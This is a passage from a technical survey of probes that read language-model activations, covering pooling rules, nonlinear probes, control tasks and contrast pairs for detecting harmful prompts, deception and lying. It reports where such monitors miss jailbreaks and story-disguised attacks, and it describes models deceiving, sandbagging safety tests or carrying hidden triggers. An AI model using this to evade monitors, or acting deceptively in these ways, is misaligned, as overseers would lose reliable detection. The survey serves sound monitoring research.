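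The pooling rule also mattered for some short attacks. Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to the attack prompts, for example by adding a suffix. The linear mean probe missed 70% of these, while attention and rolling attention each missed 2.4%. The moving average missed 3%, so most of this gain doesn't require hidden layers or learned weights. A better pooling rule helped little on attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story, where no short passage looks harmful. The linear mean missed 48% of these, attention 43% and rolling attention 42%.

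Rolling attention's overall advantage depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. When Kramár and colleagues cut that weight to a fifth and reset the thresholds, test error was 0.94% for attention and 0.88% for rolling attention. False alarms dominated this average, so the errors were close even though plain attention missed 92% of long attacks at those thresholds and rolling attention missed 10%.

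A pooling rule can also fail because the probe was trained with a different one. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling and then applied MultiMax, it raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for a probe trained with MultiMax. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on much shorter texts. It fits a direction to last-token activations and scores every token along it. Taking the maximum of these scores does worse than using the last token alone in every case tested. Class averages and correlations at other tokens may differ from those at the last one, so the result is evidence against switching rules after training rather than against the maximum itself.

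Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests, had a lower test error (2.04%) than any of these probes but cost more than 10,000 times as much. A combined system used the rolling attention probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash. It had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars overlap.

### Automated search and long training texts

Kramár and colleagues also tried to improve attention pooling with AlphaEvolve, an automated search system from Google DeepMind. It has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs.

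An early winner was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. In the final design, two learned matrices P and G transform the output h_t of a small network at each token:

V_t = (Ph_t) ⊙ softplus(Gh_t).

The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication of the two vectors. Softplus makes any number positive, so the second factor acts as an adjustable gate. For each component of V, the probe takes the highest value over all tokens and the negative of the lowest, then combines these in a linear score. Training adds an L1 penalty and a second penalty that discourages the rows or columns of P from duplicating one another.

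The search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one on its own measure of test error. The gain was smaller in the main comparison, where Kramár and colleagues retrained the design on their final data and test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. They attribute part of the shortfall to noise, since a search over thousands of designs also favors those that scored well by chance. The new design was not significantly better than the hand-designed rolling attention probe. The data used to score candidates included long prompts, which gave the search some help in finding designs that handle them.

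The more direct remedy is to train on long prompts. A plain attention probe trained this way had the lowest test error of any probe, 2.38%. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training on long texts can produce the larger logit gap that the probe needs in the worked example.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. At the width of Llama-3.3-70B, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes, so a training set of such prompts doesn't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues had to build a system that kept moving data in and out of it. Rolling attention gets most of the benefit without that expense. On a range of shorter texts where training and test data were alike, plain attention did at least as well as rolling attention, so the window mainly helps when test texts are longer than training texts.

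### Predicting an answer from unfinished reasoning

Models also produce long texts when they reason before answering. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to four-option general-knowledge questions, using only the activations up to some point in its reasoning. They trained an attention probe on randomly chosen opening portions of the text and tested it at every position in 528 held-out responses.

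The attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe and about 28% for chance. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, which suggests that the original attention probe decoded the answer from the activations rather than computing it.

At each position, the linear probe read one token's activation, while the attention probe could use every token so far. Boppana and colleagues explain the linear probe's failure by saying that the model updates its answer at particular tokens, and that any given later token may not encode that answer. They do not report a linear probe on the average of the same tokens, so the 56-point gap does not measure how much attention adds to averaging.

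Tuning may also have widened the gap. Boppana and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the attention probe, with accuracies from 25% to 88%, and then trained the linear probe with the best of these combinations. The linear probe might have done better with its own search. The result strongly supports using more than one token for this task, but it doesn't show how much of the gain requires learned weights.

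The probe is useful in any case. Without retraining, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to harder science questions with 67.8% accuracy. On the general-knowledge questions, stopping the model once the probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% while keeping 97% of the original accuracy.

### Image models

The evidence on when learned pooling helps is clearer for image models, because researchers have tested it on models trained in many ways. Modern image models often split a picture into patches and compute an activation for each, much as a language model does for each token. Some also have a summary token that represents the whole picture.

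Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, compared linear and attention probes on such models. In their design, each of several learned queries computes its own weights over the patches and pools its own learned projection of the activations. A linear classifier reads the pooled vectors side by side. These are accuracies on ImageNet, the collection that Alain and Bengio used:

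| Probed model | Main training task | Linear probe | Attention probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | Removing noise from images | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |
| SimMIM, base size | Filling in hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% | 13.6 |
| MAE, base size | Filling in hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
| CLIP, large size | Matching images with captions | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.1 |
| DINO, base size | Matching views of the same image | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |

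Attention pooling helps most when the model wasn't trained to summarize the whole image. CLIP and DINO are, so their summary tokens already contain most of what a classifier needs. A model trained to fill in missing patches or remove noise can leave that information spread across the image's tokens. The gain also shrinks as MAE gets larger, from 17.2 points for the small version to 3.3 for the large one.

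Psomas and colleagues tested the parts of the design separately on the base-size MAE. A linear probe on the average patch scored 66.7%, and a single learned query raised this to about 72%. Twelve queries scored 72.1% without the learned projections and 75.1% with them. Adding a projection to plain averaging raised the score by only 1.3 points, so weights and projections work best together. Queries that focused tightly on the object contributed most, and different queries specialized in different parts of it, such as beaks, tails and feet.

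The choice of pooling changes how the models compare. MAE trails BYOL, a model trained on whole images, by 6.6 points under linear probing but leads it by 0.5 under attention probing. If the information in the patches counts, using linear probes to measure how much each model has learned ranks the two in the wrong order.

### Features that occur together

Attention and averaging both combine token activations into a weighted sum, which loses information about which features occurred at the same token. For example, if text A has token activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and text B has (1, 0) and (0, 1), both texts have the mean (0.5, 0.5). But the product of the two numbers in each activation averages 0.5 in text A and 0 in text B, so a probe that uses these products can separate the texts.

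Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026), by Dooms, Wang and Pearce, uses this idea for models of DNA. Some proteins bind to RNA only where a certain sequence sits inside a loop. A mean over the molecule shows that the sequence and a loop are both present, but not whether they occur in the same place. Covariance pooling averages the product of every pair of features across tokens, giving the matrix (1/S) Σ x_t x_tᵀ. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes the centred version of this matrix as the simplest statistic that the mean discards. Despite the method's name, Goodfire does not subtract the mean, because doing so did not improve results.

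The full matrix would have 67 million entries for an activation of 8,192 numbers. The learned matrices L and R in the table of rules first shorten each activation, for instance to 64 numbers, which leaves 4,096 products. On the DNA model NTv3, this method predicted measurements along the genome with an R² (the share of variance explained) 52.9% higher than mean pooling. A version trained without labels raised the AUROC for predicting gene functions by 8.4%. Goodfire calls these small-scale checks and does not compare covariance pooling with attention.

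Second-order pooling is older in image research, where *Tuning Pre-trained Model via Moment Probing* (2023) applied it to frozen models. For language models, *Telling FIBS* adapts Goodfire's method to detect sabotage. Its probe reduces each activation to 64 numbers and combines the means with the covariances. Token order does not affect the probe's output, and the computation it needs grows linearly with the length of the text.

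A simple relative of covariance pooling did well on short stories. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares three rules on about 250,000 generated stories. The mean did poorly, and softmax attention often fixed on a single token. By far the best rule weighted each activation by p·x_t/S, where p is a learned direction, without making the weights add to 1. With a linear classifier v on top, the score is

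(1/S) Σ (p·x_t)(v·x_t),

which is covariance pooling with L and R reduced to one column each. The comparison concerns small models and simple texts, but it suggests that the softmax is not always the best way to learn weights. All of these rules still divide by S, however, so a short request in a very long prompt would be diluted here too.

### Where learned pooling pays

Learned pooling helps most when the evidence is in a few tokens whose positions vary, and when there are enough labelled examples to learn to recognise them. Predicting an answer from a model's reasoning probably fits this description, as does classifying images with a model trained on patches. For topics, tone or the stakes of a conversation, the mean usually performs almost as well and is safer with a small training set. The last token is worth trying when the property concerns a complete answer and the text always ends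 in the same way.

Probes for very long prompts need either a rule that limits how much the evidence is diluted, such as a rolling window, or training texts of similar length. Learned weights alone do not prevent dilution. A simple test is to insert known positive examples into harmless texts of increasing length and record when the probe's score falls below the threshold. Running the probe on the same texts without the insertions shows whether false alarms rise with length.

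## Probes with nonlinear terms or hidden layers

Covariance pooling multiplies pairs of numbers within each token's activation, so the probe is not linear in the activations. A probe with a simple pooling rule can also be nonlinear if its classifier includes products of features or a hidden layer. Alain and Bengio rejected hidden layers in 2016. Researchers have since disagreed about whether such probes still measure anything about the model, and have tested whether they detect more than a well-tuned linear probe.

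### What a linear probe cannot read

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1. One encodes whether a statement is true, and the other encodes whether a speaker affirms or denies it. The speaker is right when the product of the two numbers is positive, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive examples, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative ones.

1. Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero.
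2. To score both positive points above zero, a linear probe needs w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to b > 0. To score both negative points below zero, it needs w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to b < 0. No probe can do both.
3. Logistic regression ends up with w = 0 and a probability of 0.5 for every point. No other w has an AUROC above 0.5 either, because the scores of each class are spread symmetrically around b.
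4. The product x₁x₂ is 1 for every positive point and −1 for every negative one. A probe with this one extra feature separates the classes perfectly.

Marks and Tegmark's proof about logistic regression covers only classes with equal covariances. When the covariances differ, the log ratio of the class densities keeps its quadratic terms, and the best classifier includes them. The four points are an extreme case because the classes differ only in the correlation between the two numbers, which is 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class.

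A linear probe may still succeed at a different layer. The model's own layers are nonlinear, and if one of them computes the product and adds it to the residual stream, a linear probe can read it from there. Nonlinear terms in the probe therefore matter most for properties that the model never adds to the residual stream as a linearly readable feature, or adds only at layers the probe doesn't read.

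### Hidden layers and polynomials

An MLP probe is a small neural network. With one hidden layer, its score is v·ReLU(Ux + c) + b, where each row of the matrix U defines one hidden unit. Two hidden units with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) can separate the classes in the example, because their outputs add up to 2 for the positive points and 0 for the negative ones.

A polynomial probe adds products of the activation's numbers to the linear score. The number of products grows quickly: an activation of 4,096 numbers has 8.4 million distinct pairs, counting squares, and 11.5 billion triples. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid giving each product its own weight. Their truncated polynomial classifier raises a limited number of learned projections to each power:

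score = b + w·x + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·x)^k,

where k runs from 2 to the chosen degree and r from 1 to the chosen rank, R. In the example, x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so two projections are enough to write the product exactly.

These are the sizes for an activation of 4,096 numbers:

| Probe | Learned numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 1,049,089 |
| Polynomial of degree 5 and rank 64 | 1,052,929 |
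| Quadratic with a separate weight for every product | 8,394,753 |

The full quadratic probe is still a linear classifier on a longer list of features, so fitting it is a convex problem, unlike fitting the MLP or the low-rank polynomial.

Oldfield and colleagues reduce the difficulty by training a polynomial probe one degree at a time. They freeze a tuned logistic regression, train the quadratic term to lower the cross-entropy of the combined score, freeze that too, and continue up to degree five. Each stage produces a working classifier, so a monitor can stop once the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1 and compute the higher degrees only for uncertain prompts. This often performed as well as the full polynomial, with little more computation on average than a linear probe.

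Even the full polynomial takes little compute. For Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 numbers, it takes about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while the model itself takes roughly 27 billion per token. The larger drawbacks of a nonlinear probe are that it needs more data and its result is hard to interpret.

### Testing a probe on random labels

If a probe with a million weights predicts a property well, the model may have represented that property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from something simpler. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the probe's contribution.

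Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. To build the control task, they assign a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and use it for every occurrence of that word, so every "dog" might be tagged as a preposition. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

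Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer above the word embeddings in ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
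| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from memorizing words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time. It did not help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy. The linear probe also memorized a good deal, labelling 71% of words with their random tags.

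MLPs had a clearer advantage at finding each word's grammatical parent. An MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words. When Hewitt and Liang chose settings that also favoured selectivity, the gap narrowed from 4.9 points to 1.8. Some information about sentence structure therefore seems hard for the bilinear probe to extract, but less than there appeared to be under the default settings.

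Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe that works partly by memorizing the tags of individual words.

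Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea for probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes have a higher AUROC than these controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B.

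### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a researcher who wants to know how much information an activation holds should use the best probe available, however complex. Let T be the tag and R the activation. The information R gives about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy on new examples is never lower in expectation. Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. From this point of view, limiting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

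They also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing. But memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

They accept an awkward conclusion of their argument. If a language model gives every sentence different activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. The activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the model. This puzzle led Alain and Bengio to linear classifiers.

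Pimentel and colleagues' estimates of the information in activations also depended on how easy it was to extract. In theory, activations from BERT, a language model that reads words in context, must hold at least as much information about a word's tag as a fixed vector for that word. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best, but the estimates for BERT were higher than those for the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages, because the probes could not extract all the information. They acknowledge that many researchers want to measure ease of extraction, and call for a rigorous definition of it.

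### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer such a definition. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels. Their online code works as follows:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
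2. Train the same probe at both ends on the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to compress the next block. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it, so 0.5 costs 1 bit and 0.9 costs 0.15.
4. Retrain on the larger set and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until the receiver has every label.

A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, so its code is long. Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. This total resembles the penalized loss of a logistic regression, with both parts measured in bits.

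They repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Variational code, real tags | Variational code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| First layer above | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| Second layer above | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

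At the embedding layer, probes are more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Each word has a single fixed vector there, so a probe can look up its random tag but cannot tell the noun "love" from the verb. The random tags still need a code more than 60% longer than the real tags do. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter description length.

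Description length thus avoids handpicking a probe size, and it accounts for how much data the probe needs, which Pimentel and colleagues' measure leaves out. It also avoids a weakness of selectivity, which is that a high control-task score need not come entirely from the probe. A control task's random tag is still a function of the word, and the activation usually identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which obtains labels by prompting the model rather than by training a classifier on its activations, reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggest the opposite.

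### Detectors and overfitting

When a probe is used for diagnosis, its score is evidence about the model, so it matters whether the model or the probe did the computation. This matters far less when the probe is used as a detector, which only has to be reliable.

For a detector, the greater concern is that a flexible probe will fit chance patterns in the training set. Suppose 1,000 training examples have random labels. If the 4,096 numbers in an activation vary independently, the one that best matches the labels will have a correlation of about 0.12 with them. Among the 8.4 million pairwise products of these numbers, the best match will have a correlation of about 0.17, and any real effect weaker than that is hard to distinguish from chance. With 69,000 examples, the highest correlation among the products falls to 0.02.

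In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments, the MLP often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company name. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate cues for plurals and proper names. A detector could make a similar mistake by combining a topic and a writing style that happened to occur together in its training examples.

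### Five methods on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes with limited data. Their 113 two-class tasks range from whether a historical figure was a politician to whether one sentence implies another. They trained on at most 1,024 examples per task, mainly with activations from Gemma-2 9B. Besides logistic regression, they tested four methods:

- logistic regression on the top principal components
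- nearest neighbours, which uses the labels of the most similar training examples
- boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees
- MLPs with one to three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units.

The setting for each method was chosen from ten options using validation data. Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC, and probes on sparse autoencoder features did not consistently outperform the five methods.

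This count of wins does not show how far ahead logistic regression was. Trying the same number of settings for each method also favors the simpler ones. Ten penalty strengths cover the full range that Kantamneni and colleagues considered for logistic regression. For the MLP, they tried ten random combinations of depth, width, learning rate and weight decay out of a possible 225. The MLP might have won a few more tasks with a longer search. But practitioners with 1,000 examples face the same problem, because a small validation set cannot reliably pick the best of 225 probes.

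### Polynomial probes for harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues used a far larger dataset, WildGuardMix, which contains harmful and harmless prompts, including many written to get past a model's safeguards. It has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples, and they kept a fifth of the training examples for validation. All their probes took as input the average activation over the prompt. They matched the MLP to the polynomial in size and tuned the logistic regression over six penalty strengths.

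The scores are F1, given as percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful. The last two columns show how much higher the polynomial probe scored than the linear probe.

| Probed model | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test | Lead on validation data | Lead on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
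| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 2.08 | 1.24 |

The polynomial probe was ahead on all four models, by 0.9 points on average, and the MLP gained 0.5. With 1,700 test prompts, chance alone can move a single score by about a point, although some of that error cancels when two probes are compared on the same prompts. Every probe lost between 9 and 14 points from validation to test, so the shift between the two sets mattered much more than the kind of probe. On Qwen, that shift removed almost all of the polynomial's advantage.

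The choice of layer explains part of the polynomial probe's remaining lead. The table reports the better of two layers for each model, and for Llama-3.2-3B these were layers 16 and 20. In a wider search, both probes did best on validation data at layer 12. At that layer, the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test data and the polynomial probe 84.78, which cut the lead from 1.24 points to 0.16. The linear probe at layer 12 also scored slightly higher than the polynomial probe at layer 16, which has a million more weights.

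The gain was larger than average for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals and on requests involving social stereotypes. A possible but untested explanation is that harm in these categories depends on a combination, such as a question about a home address together with the name of a private person, each of which may be harmless alone.

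The polynomial also did better on data from other sources, though a flexible probe might be expected to do worse there. Oldfield and colleagues tested the Gemma probes, without retraining, on ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts from real users, about 7% of them toxic. F1 rose from 46.3 for the linear probe to 57.7 for the polynomial. Recall rose from 78.7% to 82.2%, and the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%. Changing the threshold alone could not have improved both. On an OpenAI moderation test set, F1 rose less, from 66.3 to 69.0.

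These results come from one model and from layer 40, which is unfavorable to the linear probe. On WildGuardMix, the polynomial probe led by 1.6 points at that layer, twice its lead at layer 32. The datasets also use different standards for harm. For example, the polynomial probe flagged a ToxicChat request for a love story in which the girl dies, although the dataset labels it harmless. The comparison is still the best evidence that a nonlinear probe trained on plenty of data can perform well under distribution shift.

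Oldfield and colleagues present interpretability as another advantage, since one can calculate exactly how much any pair of numbers contributes to the score. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the score was 18.11, and the strongest pairs added only 0.005 each. The contributions are spread over so many pairs that a human reader can learn little from them.

### Results from 2026

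Recent comparisons have mostly found little or no gain from nonlinear probes. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) probed whether models keep track of which way an observer faces after a series of turns. They reached the same conclusions with MLP probes as with linear ones, so they used linear probes for the main experiments. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) found that nonlinear classifiers did about as well as linear ones at telling poems from prose and safe from unsafe replies, though they used summaries of the model's attention patterns rather than activations.

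In Moustafa and colleagues' lie-detection tests, a polynomial probe did worse than logistic regression, but they trained it on only about one seventieth as many examples as Oldfield and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues found that the nonlinear xRFM no longer outperformed the linear probe once they tuned the linear probe's penalty.

### When to add nonlinear terms

With about 1,000 labelled examples, the evidence favours logistic regression, and time is better spent tuning the penalty and choosing the layer than searching over MLPs. With tens of thousands of examples, a gain of around one point from a nonlinear probe is plausible, and it may be larger for particular kinds of harm. A nonlinear probe is also more promising when the designer can read only one layer, because the designer cannot then apply a linear probe to a different layer where the model has already combined the relevant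 features.

Adding a low-rank quadratic term to a frozen logistic regression is a cautious way to start. At rank 64 and a width of 4,096, the term has about 262,000 weights, a quarter as many as the full polynomial, and the designer can remove it without retraining the linear part. The validation data should come from a different source than the training data because, as in the Qwen result, a lead of nearly two points on similar data can vanish on data from another source. It is also worth breaking the results down by category, since a small average gain may come from a few kinds of request that the linear probe handles badly.

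Comparing linear and MLP probes can help show how a property's representation changes across layers. If an MLP probe can read a property at layer 10 but a linear probe can read it only from layer 14 onward, the layers in between may be turning it into a form that later layers can easily use. That conclusion requires a control task or a description length measurement at both layers, to rule out the possibility that the MLP probe computed the property itself.

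## Gains from training examples, prompts and larger models

Oldfield and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examples to gain about a point from a nonlinear probe. Researchers can sometimes gain more by keeping the same classifier and changing its training examples, the text the model reads before the probe scores it, or the model itself.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that differ only in the property the probe should detect. Suppose differences in topic give one number in the activation a standard deviation of 3, while the property shifts that number by 1. With 50 unrelated examples in each class, the difference between the class averages has a standard error of 3√(2/50) = 0.6 from topic alone, more than half the size of the property's effect. With 50 pairs that each share a topic, the topic cancels within every pair and this error disappears. But any other difference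 between the two sides remains, perfectly correlated with the label.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built pairs for deception that later work uses as a baseline. Their recipe, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes it, runs as follows:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about blue whales, and present it as the model's reply.
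2. Put one of two instructions before it. One reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive".
3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the text stops at a point like "The blue whale is the".
4. Train a logistic regression on the activations of the remaining reply tokens to predict which instruction came first.
5. To score a new reply, average the probe's scores over its tokens.

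Both sides contain the same statement, so its truth alone cannot predict the label. But how well the statement fits the instruction could predict it, because a true ending is expected after the honest instruction and surprising after the deceptive one. Step 3 removes most of that clue.

The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading and on models that deliberately underperformed in safety tests. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges whole replies by their average score. Correcting this error lowered recall at 1% false positives from 96% to 73.2% on a set of role-playing scenarios but did not change the AUROCs.

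In the comparison of 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of factual statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers of Gemma-2 9B.

They also had a language model write 57 new pairs of instructions, some about specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. Over ten deception datasets, the original pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the new pair that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Using the best deception-specific pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the test results. The largest gain came on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to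 lie, where a pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC for known facts from 0.374 to 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain a much stronger signal than probes trained with these instructions detect.

Varied instructions did not reliably help on other models. Cooney and colleagues tried them on 31 models and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The median fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B, but it fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

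One reason may be that instructions introduce other differences between statements. A true statement complies with an instruction to be honest and breaks an instruction to deceive, so a probe may learn to detect broken instructions instead of lies. To test for this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that tracks compliance ranks the wrong answer as more truthful.

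In two further tests, the false answer was either the more probable one or the private belief of a character the model was playing. All eight earlier linear probes examined, which differ mainly in their training data, failed at least one of the three tests, and many also failed when the model was playing a role. A linear probe trained on elementary facts, with added answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. Like negated statements in a truth probe's training set, the added answers separate the label from something that had always accompanied it.

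### A handful of positive examples

Confirmed cases of a model deceiving people may be very rare, while examples of ordinary behaviour are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether many negatives can make up for few positives. They trained probes to detect spam emails with Gemma-2 9B and dishonest MASK answers with Llama-3.3-70B. For each number of positives, they used either an equal number of negatives or all they had, which was 1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK. These are the average gains from using all the negatives, over the five best probes:

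| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, email-trained probe | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, email-trained probe | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

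A simple calculation for difference of means gives a similar gain. If one number in the activation has variance σ² within each class, the difference between the class averages has an error variance of σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, that is 0.40σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.20σ², the same as with ten of each. Extra negatives can therefore help about as much as doubling a balanced training set, but no more, because they don't reduce the error in the positive average. With 100 positives, 1,750 negatives also roughly halve the error variance, but there is much less error to remove. The calculation assumes that test data resembles training data, which may be why the gain did not carry over to text messages.

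Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam from the few real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the positives this way added 0.026 to AUROC and 10.4 points to recall, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made results worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, so a large batch can shift the average activation of the positive class towards patterns typical of GPT-4o mini's writing. Results worsened most for the probe that compares an activation with each class average.

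Tyagi and Heimersheim found that larger models needed fewer positive examples. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the trend was clearest with ten positive examples or fewer. It was uneven, though, and on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion one. Examples from the setting where a detector will run can also help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes with 32 such examples.

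### Asking the model whether it lied

A designer can also help a probe by adding a question after the text, such as "Did you lie?", and reading the activation where the model answers. To answer, the model has to combine information from the whole conversation at a token whose position the designer knows, which reduces the need for a rule to pool activations across tokens.

Cooney and colleagues trained a probe to detect lying. They asked a model which country a famous city is in, instructing it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Then they asked whether it had lied and trained the probe on the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The model answers "no" both when it was honest and when it denies a lie, so the probe cannot distinguish these cases from the answer alone. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used a similar approach in 2024 to detect models with a hidden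 trigger for bad behaviour.

Their main test used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answered each one twice, once after an instruction that encouraged honesty and once after one that encouraged lying, with 64 versions of each. The 31 models ranged from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. A few of them show how loosely a probe's score follows a model's capability, which Cooney and colleagues took from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

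| Probed model | Capability index | Contrast-pair probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
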